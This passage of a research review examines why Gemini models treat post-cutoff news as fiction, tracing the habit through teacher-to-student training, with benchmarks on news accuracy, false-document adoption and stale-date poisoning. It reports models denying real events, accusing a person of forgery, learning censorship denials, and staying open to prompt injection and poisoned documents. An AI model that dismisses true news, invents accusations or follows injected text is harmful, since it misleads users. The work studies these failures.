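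He also studied censorship, with a Qwen model as the teacher and a small Llama model as the student. After training, the student denied about 35% of well-documented facts on subjects that the Chinese government censors, up from about 1%. Only 4 of the 20,000 examples touched on such subjects, so filtering them out could hardly have helped. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers lowered the rate to roughly 5%. The equivalent for dates would be to add examples in which a model treats a document from after its cutoff as ordinary. DeepMind's replacement of the 734 answers is some evidence that this would work.

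Neither study explains how training on answers that never mention a date can make a student model doubt dates. DeepMind leaves two main possibilities open. Some of the remaining answers may contain mild forms of the same habit that the filter missed, such as needless suspicion about a user's premise. Or the student may learn from the answers as a whole to behave like the sort of assistant that would write them, even in new situations. Both would fit the weighted average, so the results in the table don't distinguish between them.

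The researchers have evidence against a stranger explanation, which Anthropic calls subliminal learning. In that research, a student model trained on number sequences written by a teacher model that preferred owls came to prefer owls itself. This happens only when the teacher and student share a base model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different base models, yet the doubt about recent news still passed between them.

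The student probably doesn't need to believe that it is Gemini, either. Conmy tested this idea on another trait he studied, the despair that Gemma 3 expresses when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. He removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but expressed just as much despair. Date disbelief could work differently, since DeepMind found that the traits it studied did not all respond the same way to a change of teacher.

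The experiments also used Olmo's prompts throughout. The researchers did not repeat the swap on the prompts Google uses, so they haven't shown which examples in Google's fine-tuning data matter most, or whether replacing a few hundred answers there would be enough.

### Other explanations

DeepMind's results explain how one Gemini model could get the habit from another, but not how the first model got it. The experiments are relevant to each of the three common suggestions for where it began.

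One explanation is that a model has seen the present year only in forecasts and fiction. If its training text ends in January 2025, that text can include plans and predictions for 2026 and novels set in that year, but no real news from it. In that text, any passage that describes an event of March 2026 in the past tense must be invented or mistaken. A model could learn that such passages are fiction, and this rule would be right for every document in its training data. The rule fails once people use the model, because by then real reports from 2026 exist.

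This may well explain why Gemini brings up ideas such as satire and simulation. But neither this nor an old year learned in pre-training can be the whole cause, since DeepMind's student models shared their pre-training and only some of them doubted the date. Conmy's results support this. He gave 64 documents dated 2026 to each of eight Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models, which assumed that the year was 2023 or 2024. None of their summaries expressed any doubt about the date.

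Still, Gemini's pre-training could make the habit easier to learn. Training Olmo's base model on Gemini's answers would test whether that pre-training is necessary. It would not be if the resulting model also treated the date as doubtful. Otherwise, the habit would seem to require both the right teacher and the right base model.

Another suggestion is that training against trickery has made the model too suspicious. Developers train models to spot false premises, resist disguised harmful requests, and ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents. A model that has learned to expect tricks might see one in a surprising news story, as Gemini seemed to do when it made its accusations against Karpathy.

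DeepMind's experiments offer some evidence against this. The researchers also swapped or deleted the 2,327 prompts for which an answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation, more than three times the number for which an answer mentioned a date. They did the same with 210 prompts for which an answer refused the request (89 of them from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts) and with 540 that involved role-play. None of these changes affected date disbelief more than the researchers expected. If the student had mainly learned general suspicion, changing the simulation prompts should have had a much larger effect.

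That evidence concerns only what passes from teacher to student. Training against trickery could still have created the habit in an earlier Gemini, and later models could then have learned it mainly from answers about dates. The accusations are weak evidence that the habit began this way, because a model that was certain of the year would need some explanation for Karpathy's articles, and forgery is an obvious one.

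The third suggestion is that reinforcement learning produced the habit, perhaps by rewarding a model for noticing that a task was artificial. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by the same team, compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had gone through all of Google's training, with versions made by giving the base models only Google's supervised fine-tuning. The two kinds of model scored similarly on tests of misbehaviour, refusals and cheating at programming tasks, and on a sample of 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The Gemini 3 Flash that doubted the date in the 800-prompt test was one of the versions trained without reinforcement learning.

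So Gemini 3 Flash did not need reinforcement learning of its own to doubt the date. But the behaviour may have started in the reinforcement learning of an earlier model and then spread through training on that model's answers. The DeepMind team notes that once a teacher model has a behaviour, for instance from reinforcement learning, the behaviour becomes easier to pass on. It also limits its conclusion to Gemini and warns that future versions may differ.

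The experiments support imitation of a teacher model more strongly than the other explanations, at least as the immediate cause in Gemini 3 Flash. The habit may have started long before Gemini 3. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, users complained that Gemini 2 models treated 2025 as the future or dismissed anything newer than their knowledge as a typo. One user found that nothing would convince the model otherwise. These complaints would fit a habit passed down through several generations, although unrelated models could also make the same mistake.

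### How common is it outside Gemini?

DeepMind also ran its tests on GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and describes date disbelief as a trait that Gemini has and other models do not. It chose the trait because Gemini was known for it, so the comparison doesn't show that other model families never doubt dates, but it does suggest that they doubt them much less often on this task.

Some older models can clearly distinguish recent news from falsehoods. *Beyond Belief* (2026) gave three models released in mid-2024 466 credible news items and 490 fact-checked false claims, all published since September 2024. On average, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o mini each rated the news items 2.1 to 2.4 points more credible than the false claims. The events were too recent to be in the models' training data, so the models must have relied on other clues, such as style and plausibility.

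The genuine and false items came from different sources and had different formats, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The gap hardly changed when the researchers removed quotations, attributions and the names of American politicians from the false claims, so those features explain little of it, but other differences in style still could. The gap also only shows that the models believed the genuine items more than the false ones, so they may still have doubted the genuine ones.

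Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested whether an unexpected date in the system prompt makes models less accurate. They gave six open models from five developers questions whose answers did not depend on the date, and changed only the date in the prompt. No model's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount with any date they scored from 2024 to 2026. They then used a search algorithm to look for more disruptive dates in any year, and two Llama models did much worse with some of the dates it found. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, lost 36.5 percentage points of accuracy on general-knowledge questions when the date was in the year 3846.

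Zahran and colleagues attribute most of Llama's losses to refusals triggered by the date. The other four models, from Hugging Face, IBM, Mistral and OpenAI, had no significant losses even on the dates the algorithm found. So a strange date can hurt the performance of a model outside the Gemini family, but the dates that did so were far from any a user would normally supply. The test could also miss the kind of doubt jefftk saw, because a model can treat the year as fictional and still answer a math question correctly.

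ChatGPT's denials about Maduro show that models from other developers can also dismiss real news. The denials continued well after the first day. In April 2026, a blogger published *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026) on In That Howling Infinite, a long conversation in which ChatGPT denied the capture. Such conversations show that the failure happens but not how often, since people rarely publish the ones in which a chatbot gets the news right. They also leave it unclear whether the model treated the date as doubtful or relied too heavily on its training data.

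It is also unclear how often newer Gemini models doubt the date. Besides the eight older models, Conmy tested his 64 documents on Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none of the 192 summaries expressed doubt. He had expected some doubt because of DeepMind's results, so he could not tell whether the behavior was absent or his test was too weak to reveal it. He left out the Gemini Pro models, which always reason before answering, because he did not trust the summaries of their reasoning.

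His result is good evidence against a high rate of doubt on this particular task, but weak evidence against a low one. If a model doubted the date in 5% of such summaries, the chance of seeing no doubt in 64 would be 0.95^64, or about 4%. If it did so in 1% of them, the chance would be 53%. We can also infer little from the result about harder situations, such as an argument over the year or search results full of startling news, which is where users have noticed the problem.

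Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, and neither DeepMind's experiments nor Conmy's check covers it or the other leading models of late 2026. These models may no longer treat recent news as fiction. But if Google still trains new Gemini models on answers from older ones, the behavior could survive unless someone has deliberately replaced the answers that teach it. Repeating DeepMind's 800-prompt test on the current models, with search results and disputes about the year added, would show whether the behavior persists.

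## Do models change their answers when newer documents contradict their memory?

A model can treat a document as fiction in its reasoning and still answer from it, as Gemini 3.0 Pro usually did for jefftk. Most tests score only the final answer. In February 2026, the best chatbots with web search correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about the day's news, and most errors happened because a search missed the right article. There is much less evidence on whether the same chatbots would have rejected a false article.

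### Three kinds of test

Some tests include questions whose answers depend on the date, such as "Who is the head of government of Japan?" A model can fail because it never learned of the latest change, or because it learned of it but still gives the older name.

Other tests use questions about events too recent to be in the model's memory. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025. A model should look this up if it can search, and otherwise say that it doesn't know.

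In a conflict test, researchers give the model a document that contradicts what it learned in training. For example, they might ask who a country's finance minister is to find out what the model remembers, then show it an article that names someone else and repeat the question to see whether it changes its answer.

TempLAMA and SituatedQA, from around 2021, were early collections of date-dependent questions. RealTimeQA began in 2022 and released about ten questions a week from news quizzes. The best systems with retrieval scored about 60% at first and in the low 80s by 2024, according to Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. FreshQA has 600 fixed questions, some with answers that change over time. ClashEval, from 2024, tested conflicts by giving models documents with altered facts.

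Fixed questions become less useful as models improve. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) gave FreshQA to seven recent models without internet access. Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% of the questions correctly, and 46.8% of those with fast-changing answers. LiveNewsBench uses new questions about recent events. On 200 of these, mostly about November and December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.5% without search. Some of those correct answers were good guesses. When asked which American agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, several models named the CIA because of its long history of covert operations abroad.

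### When a model remembers both answers

A model can give an outdated answer even when the newer fact is in its memory. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database. The offices were those of heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. For each change, the researchers compared the probabilities that four small open base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, gave to the old and new names.

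The models preferred the outdated name in 53% to 54% of cases. This is weak evidence of a bias towards outdated names, because a model with no information about either person would prefer the older name about half the time.

To find cases where the model knew the newer name, Hossain and colleagues put a date in the question, as in "As of 2023, who was...?" They kept only the changes for which the model gave the newer name a reasonably high probability when asked this way. Depending on the model, 4% to 10% of these were conflict cases, in which the model preferred the newer name when the question had a date and the older name when it didn't. Adding a date in front of the question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflict cases. Some of that success was expected, since the researchers had used dated questions to select the cases.

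The researchers describe the problem as preference rather than missing knowledge, but their figures support this for only a minority of outdated answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the conflict cases make up about 7% of all the changes, or roughly an eighth of those where the model preferred the older name. Adding a date to the question is an easy fix for these cases, but for most of the others the model presumably needs a document.

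### Two adoption rates

When a model has a document that contradicts its memory, it can make two opposite mistakes, so researchers need two rates to measure them:

- **Correct adoption rate:** how often the model follows the document when the document is right and its memory is wrong.
- **False adoption rate:** how often the model follows the document when the document is wrong and its memory is right.

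A good model has a high correct adoption rate and a low false adoption rate. Both rates are 100% for a model that accepts every document and 0% for one that ignores every document.

The table compares four imaginary models, on the assumption that each always gives either the document's answer or the one it remembers, and that exactly one of those two answers is right.

| Model | Correct adoption | False adoption | Overall accuracy if half the documents are false | Overall accuracy if 5% are false |
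|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every document | 100% | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| Ignores every document | 0% | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| Believes half of them at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Checks where documents come from | 92% | 20% | 86% | 91% |

The gap between the two rates shows how well a model distinguishes true documents from false ones. It is 72 points for the model that checks sources and zero for the others. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. When only 5% of the documents are false, the model that accepts everything scores higher than the one that checks, which rejects some true documents. With these figures, checking improves accuracy only when more than about 9% of the documents are false. Below that level, it can still be worthwhile if accepting a false document would do much more harm than rejecting a true one.

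A test that contains only accurate documents will therefore rank the most credulous model first. Most tests on recent news are of this kind.

### The day's news

Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC news services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write 25 five-option questions a day from each service's articles, 2,100 in total. One question asked which city hosted the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. They put the questions to all the chatbots in parallel with web search on, and each question included the current date.

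| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, which may have given it a small advantage. The researchers estimated that advantage at no more than about one percentage point. They also repeated the American and Canadian questions with search off, and accuracy fell by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing would score 20%, so the models could often infer an answer from what they already knew about the subject.

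The answer options made the task easier. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions both ways, and average accuracy was 87% with options and about 71% when the models had to write their own answers. The BBC is also prominent on the web, so chatbots would probably do worse on news from smaller outlets. Still, a model that routinely dismissed recent news as invented would be very unlikely to score 95%.

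Zhang and colleagues asked harder questions, which have no answer options and each require information from several articles about one event. They gave every model the same search tool, with up to five searches and five page visits per question.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
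| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% |

A model can score low with search for reasons other than disbelieving what it read. Kimi K2 Thinking failed to use the correct format for a search or page visit on 44% of questions. Scores also depend on the search software. GPT-5.2 rose to 90% with OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 40% with Anthropic's. Gemini 3 Pro scored 70% when allowed three searches, 60.5% with five and 74.5% with seven, which suggests that its results vary a good deal from run to run.

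### Failure to search, to find and to believe

A model can miss new information because it never searches, because it finds the wrong article, or because it finds the right one and doesn't use it. Each failure needs a different remedy, but most benchmarks record only that the answer was wrong.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested whether models search when they should. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, and 200 general-knowledge questions that a model could answer from memory. Each question had a "not enough information" option. Of the news questions, 117 contained a clue about time, such as a year or the word "recent". The table gives the share of questions on which each model searched, for three of the five models.

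| Model | News, with a time clue | News, without one | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 1% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | 0% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because a coding mistake kept GPT-5 mini from receiving an instruction meant for every model, to search only for current or obscure facts. Mistral Small did receive it and may have followed it too strictly. It was right on 38 of the 39 news questions where it searched. It didn't search on the other 152, and it answered "not enough information" to 90 of them, although a search might well have supplied the answer.

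The effect of the time clue is more informative because it appears within each model's own results. Without a clue, a model must infer unprompted that the subject may be too recent for its memory. All three models were less reliable at this than at responding to a word such as "latest". The questions with and without clues also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

Once a model does search, the main difficulty is finding the right article. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant or hadn't retrieved anything. In another 32.7%, it had found an article on the same subject with different details. Retrieval problems therefore account for more than 70% of the errors, but the categories don't distinguish chatbots that never searched from those that searched and found nothing relevant.

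Errors of this sort were most common in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages. One BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the models answered from English-language sources, which gave 10% to 12%. The English figure wasn't necessarily false, and a chatbot that gives it is still relying on a document, though not the one the question was about. Every query was sent from the United States, which may have made English results more likely.

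Models rejected or failed to use the right article much less often. The researchers attributed 123 errors (8.2% of the total, or about 1% of all answers) to a model overriding retrieved evidence with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. This category made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 5.8% to 9.7% for the other models. But Gemini 3 Pro made few errors overall, so this comes to about 28 of its 2,100 answers. GPT-5 made more than twice as many errors overall, so a share of 5.8% to 9.7% would be between 18 and 31 answers.

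These figures probably understate how often models treat the news as doubtful. Every question gave the current date, which removes one reason for doubt. The answer options also presupposed that the event had happened, so a model could pick the right city or number even if it treated the story as fiction. Asking whether the event had happened, without giving the date, would be more likely to expose disbelief about the date of the kind seen in Gemini.

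Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, may have shown similar behavior. Pathirage and Srijomkwan recorded 79 news questions on which the model appeared to search but then declined to answer. In 31 of these, it mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. The researchers suspect their own setup was at fault. It limited the length of the model's output and used a second step to extract the answer, so the search results may never have reached that step. Even without search results, a model should not call a question fictional just because its date is after the training cutoff.

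A model may also answer with the old fact when its context contains both the old and the new one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with 100 questions about facts that software had stored for an AI agent. For 74 of them, the stored text included both a current statement and an outdated one. The model answered 19 of these 74 correctly when given 64 tokens of retrieved text but only 9 when given 512, although both statements were present each time.

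The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because 11 answers went from right to wrong and only one went from wrong to right. The paper suggests that competing versions of a fact make a model more vulnerable to extra text. But the model also lost a net three correct answers on the other 26 questions, which had no outdated statement. That is 12% of those questions, compared with 14% of the 74, so the extra text alone may have caused most of the loss. The low scores are more striking than the drop, since even with the shorter text the model answered only about a quarter of the conflict questions correctly.

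### When the new claim is false

A chatbot that answers questions about accurate news well may still mishandle false news. Suzgun and colleagues tested this indirectly by changing one detail in questions about real events from the United States and Canada. For example, a BBC article had reported that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, and had attributed that figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. The altered question asked what percentage the Heritage Foundation had given. The researchers added an "insufficient information" option and asked four chatbots 100 such questions each. They also checked each model's reasoning to see whether it had noticed the false detail.

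| Chatbot | Correct answers | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

On ordinary questions from the same four days, the four chatbots scored between 88% and 96%. GPT-5's 19% is close to the 17% it would get by guessing among six options.

The scores may exaggerate how credulous the models are. Someone who remembered the 53% figure but not its source might reasonably choose 53%, and a chatbot writing a free-form answer could give the figure and correct the attribution. The second column of results is better evidence. GPT-5 didn't detect the false detail in 64% of the questions, even though it could search for the real story. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected most of the false details but often chose a wrong option anyway.

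These results aren't strictly false adoption rates, because the false claim came from the user rather than a document and the events were too recent for the models to have a correct memory of them. They still show that a chatbot can be very accurate about real news and accept many false claims about it. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 differed by less than 9 points in the main test but by 44 points in how often they noticed a false detail.

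*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) comes closer to comparing the two rates. It studies how a model responds when its context contains both an outdated text and an update. The model often repeated the outdated fact. But when the update explicitly named the question, the model adopted a false value nearly as readily as a true one. In that setup, anyone who controls the wording of an update can largely control the answer. This is a clear security problem, but it isn't necessarily poor judgement by the model, which could not have detected the false value if nothing in the context counted against it.

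### Varying date and truth separately

Researchers often create the false documents in these tests by taking a true statement and changing a name, number or source, or by having a language model do it. This takes little work and makes scoring easy, but it leaves out many of the cues readers use to judge real documents. An altered article keeps the tone and detail of honest reporting, while a real hoax may come from an unknown site, favor one political side, or contradict every other outlet. A model could therefore do badly on altered articles and well on real hoaxes, or the reverse.

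Tests also tend to mix up a document's date with its truth. If all the new documents are accurate, a model can succeed by trusting anything recent. If researchers make false documents by moving old events to future dates, a model can succeed by distrusting anything recent. To find out which a model does, researchers would have to vary the two separately:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
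| Event before the model's cutoff | An accurate article about a minister's successor | The same article with another person's name |
| Event after the model's cutoff | An accurate article about a minister's successor | The same article with another person's name |

Researchers can't change the date of a real event without making the article false, but they can test models with different cutoffs. An article from November 2025 is newer than Claude Haiku 4.5's training text, which ends in July 2025, but older than GPT-6 Astra's cutoff of 30 April 2026. The same pair of articles could therefore fill the bottom row for one model and the top row for the other. Each model should also see articles from both sides of its own cutoff, so that researchers don't mistake a model that follows most documents for one that follows those with recent dates.

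The researchers would also need to give the models a fair way to tell true claims from false ones, because a model can't use its memory to check claims about events after its cutoff. They could add a second document, such as a government list of ministers, that supports the true article and contradicts the altered one. They should tell every model the real date, so that confusion about the present doesn't affect the results.

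The table shows how often four imaginary models might adopt the article's claim in each case.

| Model | True, before cutoff | False, before cutoff | True, after cutoff | False, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every document | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distrusts anything after its cutoff | 95% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Trusts anything after its cutoff | 95% | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| Weighs the evidence | 95% | 10% | 90% | 15% |

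A test that used only true articles from after the cutoff would identify the model that rejects documents with recent dates but give the other three similar scores. A conventional conflict test, with altered facts from before the cutoff, would identify only the model that accepts every document. The last two columns together distinguish every pair of models except the first and third, which the second column distinguishes.

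The experiment does not need to be large. With about 200 articles in each group, or 800 in all, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between adoption rates of 80% and 90% at the usual 5% significance threshold. They would need fewer articles if they compared the true and altered versions of the same article.

Some studies cover part of this design. *Beyond Belief* has the advantage of using real false claims rather than altered articles, but everything in it was newer than the models' training data, so it covers only the bottom row. Google DeepMind's test for date disbelief didn't compare true claims with false ones. Other studies change only the date on a document to see whether models prefer whatever looks newest.

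### How long do such results last?

Even a well-designed test describes only the models tested. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and estimated its size for a model from September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

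| Result by September 2026 | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Most of the findings no longer held, or had weakened considerably, within 15 months of publication. In 2023, for example, researchers found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews didn't exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a citation.

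A study's findings can be out of date when it is published because the models it tested are old. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on this work, cites an April 2026 study that drew conclusions about generative AI from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records of AI studies, lists one whose newest model was about three weeks old and another whose main model family was about 21 months old. Research on how models weigh documents against memory has the same problem. Pathirage and Srijomkwan published in October 2026 but used a version of GPT-5 mini from August 2025, and Hossain and colleagues used small models from around 2024. The chatbots in the daily-news study were current in February 2026, but their developers have since released newer ones.

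If the results on dates and documents last only as well as the 50 findings did, about one in five will hold at full strength for long. Which ones last probably depends on the kind of failure. The findings that expired mostly described mistakes that more capable models stopped making, such as miscounting letters or overlooking a fact in the middle of a long text. Mistral Small's failure to use its search tool and Kimi K2 Thinking's badly formatted searches look like similar mistakes, and newer models may already have stopped making them.

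Models' tendency to accept false claims may last longer. Queen and Zou found that models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when a user challenged them, which suggests that newer models are better at keeping to accurate memories. But prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that a model reads, still worked, though less well than before. A false update resembles the first problem when the model remembers the correct answer, and the second because the model must decide whether to trust outside text. A model has no memory of events after its cutoff, so for those the persistence of prompt injection is probably the better guide.

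## Can a false date mislead a model?

A false date can make an old document look newer than the text that corrects it, and a false statement of today's date can change which facts a model treats as current. In experiments, dates on documents easily misled small and older models but barely affected two leading models of late 2026. Telling a model that today's date is earlier than it really is doesn't reliably stop the model from using knowledge from after that date.

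### Where a document's date comes from

A web page can carry several dates. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), which compares the pages that AI answer engines cite with Google's results, took dates from the visible text, from hidden tags, and from fields that record when a page was published or modified. When these dates differed, the researchers preferred the publication date. The table lists other sources of dates.

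| Source of the date | Who controls it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text, such as "Updated 28 November 2026" | The author | The author can type any date. |
| Hidden publication and modification fields | The site's owner, often through automatic software | Correcting a typo can reset the modification date. |
| The page's address, if it contains a date such as "2023/03" | The site's owner | The owner can choose any date, but changing it later breaks links. |
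| The date a search engine first recorded the page | The search engine | Moving old text to a new address starts a new record. |
| The date a program collected the page | Whoever runs the program | A program can collect a very old text today. |

The author or site owner controls the dates that a reader is most likely to see, but most false dates are probably not attempts to deceive. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that most updates to web pages are minor edits, which reset the displayed date without changing the substance.

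### Do models favour documents that look new?

Fang and colleagues tested this in reranking, where a language model sorts search results by relevance. They had seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, each sort 100 passages per query. They then added an invented date to every passage and had the model sort the list again. The dates rose by one year per rank, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last.

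Every model moved passages with newer dates upward. The average date in the top ten rose by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places. But sorting by date alone would have reversed the list and raised the average by 90 years, so relevance still mattered far more. The measure probably exaggerates the effect of the dates. The original top ten had the oldest dates, so any reshuffling that brought in other passages would raise the average, even if the dates didn't cause it.

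In a second experiment, the researchers used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. After a model chose one passage from a pair, they dated that passage 1980 and the other 2025. On average, up to 25% of the choices reversed. This test has a similar weakness, since a model that reversed its choice for some other reason would also seem to favor the newer date.

More recent evidence from real search services is mixed. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) compared search results that two ChatGPT models cited with those they didn't. A cited page was newer than an uncited one about 48% of the time for one model and 54% for the other, and neither figure differed significantly from chance. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that Chinese-language AI search engines cited pages with a median age of 18 days for highly time-sensitive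 questions and 101 days for the least time-sensitive ones. Citing newer pages for time-sensitive questions is sensible, provided that the dates are right.

### How an old page can displace a correct one

Suppose someone asks on 5 December 2026 what a visa costs. A page the government published in September lists the fee as $185. A travel site's page from March 2023 lists the old fee of $160, and its wording matches the question slightly better.

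A program could rank the pages by adding a bonus for recent dates to each page's relevance score. *FRESCO* (2026) describes one such method, TempRALM, whose bonus shrinks as the gap between the question's date and the document's date grows. In this example, let the bonus be 0.2 ÷ (1 + the page's age in years).

| Page | Date shown | Relevance | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government page, $185 | 5 September 2026 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
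| Travel page, $160, real date | 5 March 2023 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Travel page, $160, after a typo is fixed | 28 November 2026 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

With the real dates, the bonus puts the government page first, although the travel page is more relevant. Once the travel site's owner fixes a typo and the date resets, the travel page, with its old fee, comes first. If the program passes only the top result to the model, the model will give the wrong fee and may well call it the latest. If the program passes both pages, the old fee will look like a correction of the new one.

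### When the model sees both versions

Even an accurate date can mislead a model if it is the wrong kind of date. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page. Each version carried the date of its last revision and the date a program had supposedly collected it. The researchers changed only the collection dates.

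In one example, the question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. A version from August 2024 named the Columbus Blue Jackets, and one from 8 July 2025 named the Boston Bruins. The revision dates alone showed that the answer was the Bruins. The researchers labelled one version as collected on 16 July and the other on 17 July, then swapped the labels.

Across 595 pages, five open models lost 38 to 51 percentage points of accuracy when the older version of a page had the collection date that matched the question. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. The models seem to have chosen the version whose date matched the one in the question. A preference for the most recently collected version wouldn't explain the drop, because the older version had the earlier collection date. Swapping the collection dates made little difference when they were months after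 the question.

A false date could easily mislead a model in practice, since some web-collection tools supply the date they collected a page. A program might fetch an old copy of a page today and also use a newer copy that it stored yesterday. If the question is about today, the old copy will have the matching date.

The same swap barely affected GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On 128 of the Wikipedia pages, their accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points, which could be chance. On 128 invented records, where the five open models lost more than 90 points, both models got everything right when set to reason at length. With less reasoning, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14 points, mainly because it gave longer answers that included the correct one. The experiment can't show whether the swap has less effect on these models because of their reasoning or other strengths, since neither can run with reasoning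 switched off.

Models can also pay too little attention to a date that matters. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. They first found questions that a model answered correctly from memory, then gave it a document with the old advice. The outdated document changed 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. With that instruction, labelling the old document "most current" had no further detectable effect.

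More capable models are also vulnerable. One outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had otherwise got right. These results suggest that an old document can often mislead a model without a false date. In other settings, a claim to be recent may be enough. *Architecture Matters* (2026) illustrates how text that describes itself as the latest information can mislead retrieval systems.

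### When the present date is false

A model's answers vary with the date that developers insert into its prompt, even when the question has nothing to do with dates. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with every date in 2024. A model's scores on its best and worst dates differed by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on mathematics problems. GPT-5.1's scores also varied by up to 4 points over one week in December 2025.

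No date was consistently better, so the models weren't drawing a wrong conclusion from the date. The best and worst of 366 noisy results will be far apart even if each date has only a small effect. Zahran and colleagues compared pairs of plausible dates and found that a typical change of date switched 6.6% of answers between right and wrong but moved accuracy by only about 2 points. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the number of questions the computer processed at once.

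The tests also included 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which a badly set clock can produce. Both dates are before every tested model's cutoff, but they affected accuracy no more than random dates did. For such questions, a wrong present date mostly adds noise, but it matters much more when the model has to determine what information it is supposed to have.

### The fake date tests

The most direct way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait. Yearly economic forecasts take a long time to produce enough results, so researchers use backtests, which ask for forecasts of past events. A backtest set in 2008 is fair only if the forecaster doesn't know what happened in 2009. Economists can refit a small statistical model using only data available in 2008, but a language model has already been trained on text about the financial crisis. Researchers could test only on events after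 the model's release, but a new model has few of these, and published cutoffs are too unreliable to safely add events between the cutoff and the release.

Researchers therefore often tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, a working paper from the Bank of Russia, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised a way to check whether it does so. They wrote pairs of prompts such as these:

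| | Real date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|
| Use no knowledge from after | 15 May 2002 | 15 May 2002 |
| Today's date | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 |
| US interest rate, growth and inflation | 3.0%, 3.6% and 3.5% | 3.0%, 3.6% and 3.5% |
| Forecast the interest rate for | 15 May 2006 | 15 February 2031 |

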